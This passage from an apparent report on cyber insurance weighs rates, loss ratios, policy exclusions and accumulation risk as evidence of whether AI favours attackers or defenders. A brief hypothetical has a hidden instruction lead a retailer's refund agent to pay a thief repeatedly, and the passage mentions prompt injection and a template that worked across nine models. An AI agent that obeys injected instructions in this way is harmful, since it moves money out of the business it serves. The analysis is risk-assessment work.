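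If the tool costs $1,000 a year per company, the insurer would spend $50 million to prevent 154 claims. At the average of $116,000 per claim, those claims would total about $18 million, so each dollar spent on defense would prevent about 36 cents of insured loss. The number of claims would be a more reliable measure than their total cost, which one very large claim could distort.

The attackers' half of the ratio is much harder to estimate because it requires knowing what they spend, including on failed attempts. Verizon reports that about a quarter of the known losses in closed claims went directly to the criminals, as ransoms or stolen funds. Criminals can't spend more than they earn for long, so each dollar they spend on attacks probably causes at least four dollars of insured losses on average. But the ratio depends on how much damage the next dollar causes, which may be less if the easiest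 victims are already gone. To estimate that damage, researchers would need records of what gangs pay for models, servers and staff, and would have to compare break-ins before and after a sudden change in those costs. The release of a free tool such as ARTEX is such a change, but nobody has published gangs' spending records from before and after it.

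## What cyber insurance shows

Insurers charge a fixed sum in advance and cover losses later, so they lose money if they underestimate the risk of a break-in. Insurance prices might therefore reflect a shift in the balance between attack and defense that a study of breach victims would miss. Cyber insurance prices fell worldwide in every quarter from mid-2023 to September 2026, while attackers' tools improved. Either the risk to insured companies didn't grow much, or something else pushed prices down.

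### What goes into a price

A premium is what a company pays for a policy, which usually lasts a year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay in claims. The rate is the premium divided by the limit, so a company that pays $20,000 for a $2 million limit pays a rate of 1 percent. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover, such as damage from a war. The loss ratio is an insurer's claims costs as a percentage of the premiums it earned.

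The premium must cover expected claims, the insurer's own expenses and a profit. In an invented example, a $10,000 premium covers $5,000 in expected claims, $3,000 in expenses and $2,000 in profit. If a rival enters the market and accepts a profit of $1,000, the premium falls 10 percent, to $9,000, and the loss ratio rises from 50 to 56 percent, though the risk of a breach is the same.

This competition explains at least part of the fall in rates. S&P Global (2025) reports that rates rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a wave of ransomware and began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. The Royal Gazette reports that the broker Gallagher Re attributes the decline partly to new money from investors and from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Gallagher Re also points to a real improvement, since fewer than 32 percent of ransomware victims paid a ransom in 2025. Dyson (2026) quotes Serena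 France-Hayhurst of the broker Marsh, who said insurers were competing especially hard for first-time buyers and called the British market "a bit of a bloodbath". She added that prices were still above their level before 2019, which helps explain how insurers could keep cutting them.

### Prices and losses since 2025

*Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, by the large reinsurer Swiss Re, puts the global fall in cyber insurance rates at about 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026. Swiss Re says the supply of cover still exceeds demand. Marsh reports smaller falls for 2025, perhaps partly because its index leans toward large customers. The Marsh figures below come from Dyson, Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025), Carrier Management (2026) and Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*.

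| | Global rates | US rates |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, 2025 | −13% | — |
| Swiss Re, 2026 | −5% | — |
| Marsh, July to September 2025 | −6% | — |
| Marsh, January to March 2026 | −5% | close to flat |
| Marsh, July to September 2026 | −4% | flat |

Marsh's latest figures end just before the surge of October 2026. According to the newest report, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, December 8, 2026), S&P Global Ratings sees possible US rate increases in the second half of 2027 and continued pressure on European insurers.

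Warnings about AI have had little visible effect on prices. In *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, Sellers (2026) noted in early October that the warning from JPMorgan's chief executive had not affected insurers' rates. A tenfold rise in claims would raise a loss ratio of 53 percent to 530 percent, so insurers that kept cutting prices can't have expected anything like it within the year.

The US loss ratio rose from 48.7 percent in 2024 to 53.0 percent in 2025, the highest since the pandemic's ransomware surge, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Insurers still made money at that level. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* finds most of the sector profitable but warns that further price cuts could push claims and expenses together above 100 percent of premiums.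 S&P thinks a gradual rise in prices is more likely.

### Separating price from risk

Multiplying the rate by the loss ratio gives the losses per unit of cover, which is a closer measure of risk. If the loss ratio rises from 50 to 53 percent while rates fall 10 percent, cover that cost $100 now costs $90, and claims on it fall from $50 to $47.70 (53 percent of $90). Losses per unit of cover fall by about 5 percent, even though the loss ratio rises.

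US losses per unit of cover stayed the same in 2025 if rates fell by 8.1 percent, and rose if rates fell by less. It is unclear how far US rates fell that year. AM Best says the steepest cuts came in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, but Marsh found US rates almost flat in the first quarter of 2026. The table therefore uses the two global figures for 2025, along with a case in which rates did not change.

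The second column covers primary policies, which pay first when a company has several. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives their loss ratio as 57 percent, up about 8 points. The figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators.

| If US rates in 2025 fell by | Losses per unit of cover, all policies | Losses per unit of cover, primary policies |
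|---|---|---|
| 0% | up 9% | up 16% |
| 6% | up 2% | up 9% |
| 13% | down 5% | up 1% |

Losses on primary policies therefore probably grew a little faster than the amount of cover. For the whole market, it is unclear whether losses grew faster or slower than cover. Excess policies, which pay only after a primary policy reaches its limit, did slightly better than the year before.

Timing adds to the uncertainty. An insurer earns the premium on a one-year policy gradually, so half the premium from a policy sold in July 2025 belongs to 2026. The 2025 loss ratio therefore partly reflects 2024 prices. If rates fell 5 percent in 2024 (an invented figure) and 13 percent in 2025, the average price behind the 2025 ratio was only about 9 percent lower than the year before, and losses per unit of cover fell by 1 percent instead of 5. Insurers have also been adding kinds of loss to their policies to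 attract customers, so the unit of cover has changed.

Claim counts for 2025 are inconclusive. American insurers reported 20 percent more claims but had 33 percent more policies, so claims per policy fell by about 10 percent. However, most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another policy. AM Best puts their average premium at $151, compared with $2,287 for a primary policy. The number of primary policies grew by only 13.6 percent. If all the claims came from primary policies, claims per primary policy rose by about 6 percent.

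Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer, publishes both the number and the size of its claims. Together these give its losses per policy, which don't depend on the price of insurance. Insurance Journal reports that Chubb's largest customers made about 15 claims per 100 policies in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Their average claim doubled to $4.4 million, so losses per policy rose by about a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. For midsize companies, claims became slightly rarer and about a fifth larger, and losses per policy hardly changed, at roughly $38,000. If attackers were making cheaper attempts on many more targets, claims should have become more frequent, but neither group made more in 2025. However, a few very large claims can dominate the figures for the largest customers, and the 2025 data predate the strongest AI models.

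Insured companies are also not a representative sample of all companies. S&P Global Ratings says insurers have stayed profitable partly by dropping or repricing the customers and industries that cost them most. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, of which 20 are badly defended and each have a 10 percent yearly chance of a claim, while the other 80 each have a 1 percent chance. The insurer can expect 2.8 claims a year per 100 policies. If it stops insuring the 20 badly defended companies, the rate falls to one claim per 100 policies, although no company has become safer.

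The companies that insurers drop or never covered are what Murphy and Stone call the trailing edge. Swiss Re estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized companies have cyber insurance, and 5 to 10 percent of the very smallest, compared with 60 to 70 percent of large corporations. According to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*, large companies with good security have moved some or all of their cyber risk to captives, insurers that they own, and the regulators' data leave captives out too.

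### What policies cover

An insurer that fears a risk can exclude it instead of raising the price. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND looked for signs of this in insurers' filings with American state regulators. Hinton reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) that they sorted insurers into three groups, and that one insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

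Some insurers exclude AI losses. Berkley filed wording for certain specialty policies that excludes nearly everything to do with AI, including a supplier's AI and an executive's public statements about AI. ISO, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury, property damage and certain other harms caused by generative AI. More than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions.

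Other insurers promise to cover AI losses. Munich Re insures companies against an AI system that performs badly or invents facts. Coalition covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use deepfakes.

The largest group neither explicitly covers nor explicitly excludes AI losses. Romanosky and Robinson identified this group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the existence of the exclusions. They conclude that this silence leaves a customer some chance of being paid but makes a dispute more likely.

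Suppose a hidden instruction gets the retailer's refund agent to send $900 to a stranger's card, and the thief repeats the trick a thousand times. The retailer might call this an attack on its computer system, and Swiss Re says an AI model can count as a computer system under typical policies. The insurer might reply that nobody broke in and that the retailer's own software approved every payment. Many cyber policies also exclude or tightly limit fraudulent transfers, which belong under a separate crime policy. If the crime insurer pays the $900,000, the loss does not appear in the cyber loss ratio.

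CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are withdrawing from AI risk when they should be setting standards for covering it. Most of this withdrawal seems to concern risks other than break-ins, so it is weak evidence that the balance is shifting toward attackers. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds the broadest AI exclusions in policies that protect directors and employers from lawsuits. It calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and some insurers have added wording to confirm that these policies cover attacks made with AI.

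The contract terms therefore don't suggest that insurers consider AI-assisted break-ins uninsurable, but this is weak evidence. Insurers also compete for customers by offering generous terms, and they would struggle to enforce an exclusion for AI-assisted attacks because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The filings also come from state-licensed insurers, which wrote only 28 percent of American cyber premiums in 2025. Most of the rest came from surplus-lines insurers, which take on unusual risks under lighter regulation.

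### AI losses under other labels

Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but it isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in insurance claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most insurers have no way to record AI's part in a loss, so they record it as a cyber attack, a faulty product or a lawsuit against directors. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

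If criminals use an AI agent to break into a company and the insurer records the attack as ordinary ransomware, the claim still raises the cyber loss ratio. A large wave of AI-driven break-ins at insured companies would therefore show up in that ratio even if insurers mislabeled the cause. Losses claimed under other kinds of policy could stay hidden, including some of those most relevant to premise 1, such as payments an agent was tricked into making.

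People who handle cyber claims mostly say AI has improved familiar attacks. In June, Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson that AI had affected claims largely through more convincing emails and deepfakes. The mass claims the industry fears from automated searches for flaws had not arrived. After the surge had begun, Hinton (2026) quoted a similar view from Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*. She said most gangs still get in through weak remote-access systems or buy access cheaply from other criminals.

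### One failure, many claims

Accumulation risk is the risk that one event causes losses for many policyholders. Fire insurers limit it by not insuring every house on one street. Cyber insurers can't limit it as easily, because companies in different countries and industries may depend on the same software. The NAIC notes that three providers run more than 60 percent of the world's cloud computing, and that each had a significant outage in 2025.

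Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, extend the idea to AI in *AI Catastrophe Risk* (2026). Their framework sorts AI losses into six families of events, two of which bear most directly on company agents. One is adversarial exploitation, which includes prompt injection and automated attacks. The other is failure in the AI supply chain, such as an outage at a model's developer, a faulty new version of a model, or a flaw in a widely used connector.

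A supply chain can fail without an attacker. Laux and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on July 1. Any company whose agents all relied on that model alone would have lost them all at once.

An attack can also cause a shared failure. RAND warns of universal attacks, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems. The prompt-injection template that worked against nine models in the 2025 competition was a small example.

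An insurer can have excellent results for years while carrying a large accumulation risk. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim, expects $10 million in claims a year. If it charges $20 million in premiums and the customers' risks are independent, claims will exceed premiums less than once in 600 years on average.

Now suppose that half of each customer's risk comes from a connector they all use, which fails for everyone about once in 200 years. Expected claims are the same, but in an ordinary year the insurer pays only about $5 million, a loss ratio of 25 percent. In the year the connector fails, it owes $1 billion, or 50 years of premiums. The insurer has a 95 percent chance of going ten years without such a failure, and anyone who looked only at its loss ratios over that time would think the business unusually safe.

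The insurer also needs access to $1 billion in case the connector fails. If investors want 3 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $30 million, more than all the premiums the insurer collects. A rise in accumulation risk should therefore show up first in the price of reinsurance, where much of this risk ends up, but so far it hasn't. S&P Global Ratings says reinsurance is plentiful and its terms are softening somewhat. It counts only one new cyber catastrophe bond in 2026 up to July, a $35 million bond whose investors lose money if a major cloud service fails. The agency attributes the small number to insurers not needing the money.

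Reinsurers may be underestimating the danger because no widely used AI model has failed before. Their information is also poor. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses it for or which connectors it permits. Questionnaires go out of date as companies add agents. Insurers have also been expanding cover for losses that begin with an attack on a customer's supplier, which adds to accumulation risk while rates are low.

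Policy limits leave part of this risk with insurers' customers. Swiss Re estimates that large American corporations buy an average limit of about $120 million, and that about ten losses a year over the past five years exceeded that. A $500 million loss under such a policy adds at most $120 million to insurers' claims. The loss ratio therefore understates the damage from the worst attacks.

### Which precautions reduce claims

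Backups are the precaution best supported by the claims data. The insurer Cowbell found that average ransom payments fell by about 44 percent over several years, and credits better backups and tougher negotiation. American cyber claims rose 40 percent over the period it studied, according to Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports* (2026). One would expect backups to reduce losses without reducing the number of attacks.

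Gangs have partly adapted by stealing data and threatening to publish it, and backups don't help against that. The insurer Resilience saw more of these attacks in the second half of 2025 and advised companies to put more effort into prevention. Winchester's account suggests starting with old remote-access systems and passwords that gangs can buy, since gangs that rely on these weaknesses would lose much of their business if companies fixed them.

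Allianz's cases support having a tested plan for working without AI, a precaution that companies with many agents might neglect. An outage stopped a large retailer's supply platform, on which AI handled forecasting, stock and warehouse work. Employees had to use paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Daum says the dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. A tested plan would have reduced the loss.

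Insurers see far more cases than any single company and lose money if their advice is wrong, but they don't pay for the precautions. If a $20,000 system prevents $5,000 a year in expected claims, the insurer gains when a customer buys it, but the customer may lose money. None of these reports compares similar companies with and without a given precaution, and insurers often refuse to cover companies that lack the basic ones. The claims data are therefore better evidence of which precautions help than of whether they are worth their price.

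### What the insurance market rules out

Insured losses did not rise sharply in 2025. The American loss ratio was 53 percent. If losses per unit of cover had doubled, it would have reached 97 percent with flat rates, or 112 percent if rates had fallen by 13 percent. Losses per unit of cover may have risen by up to 9 percent or fallen slightly.

Loss ratios don't include what companies had to spend on security to keep their losses steady, so they don't show that defending was cheap. Whether attack is cheaper than defense depends on that spending. If every insured company had doubled its security budget in 2025 to hold off better attacks, insurers could have reported the same 53 percent loss ratio.

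Insurers have not yet received all the claims from 2025. Third-party claims, in which customers or others sue the company that lost their data, rose 30 percent that year. These can take years to settle, and AM Best expects them to reduce profits at insurers that look profitable now. The broker Lockton reported in February 2026 that claims from earlier years were already hurting profits, according to Insurance Times.

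Falling prices are also limited evidence of what insurers expect beyond the next year. Most policies last a year, so an insurer has to estimate the risk only for that year and can raise its price afterward. An insurer that expected AI to make attacks far worse in 2028 could still sell cheap policies in 2026 to win customers.

The market has had almost no time to react to October 2026. A company that renewed its policy on September 30 will pay the old price until the end of September 2027. Even if claims ran at twice their usual level from October through December and rates stayed flat, the loss ratio for 2026 would rise only to about 66 percent, because the first nine months were normal. AM Best published the 2025 ratio in July 2026, so the 2026 ratio should appear around July 2027.
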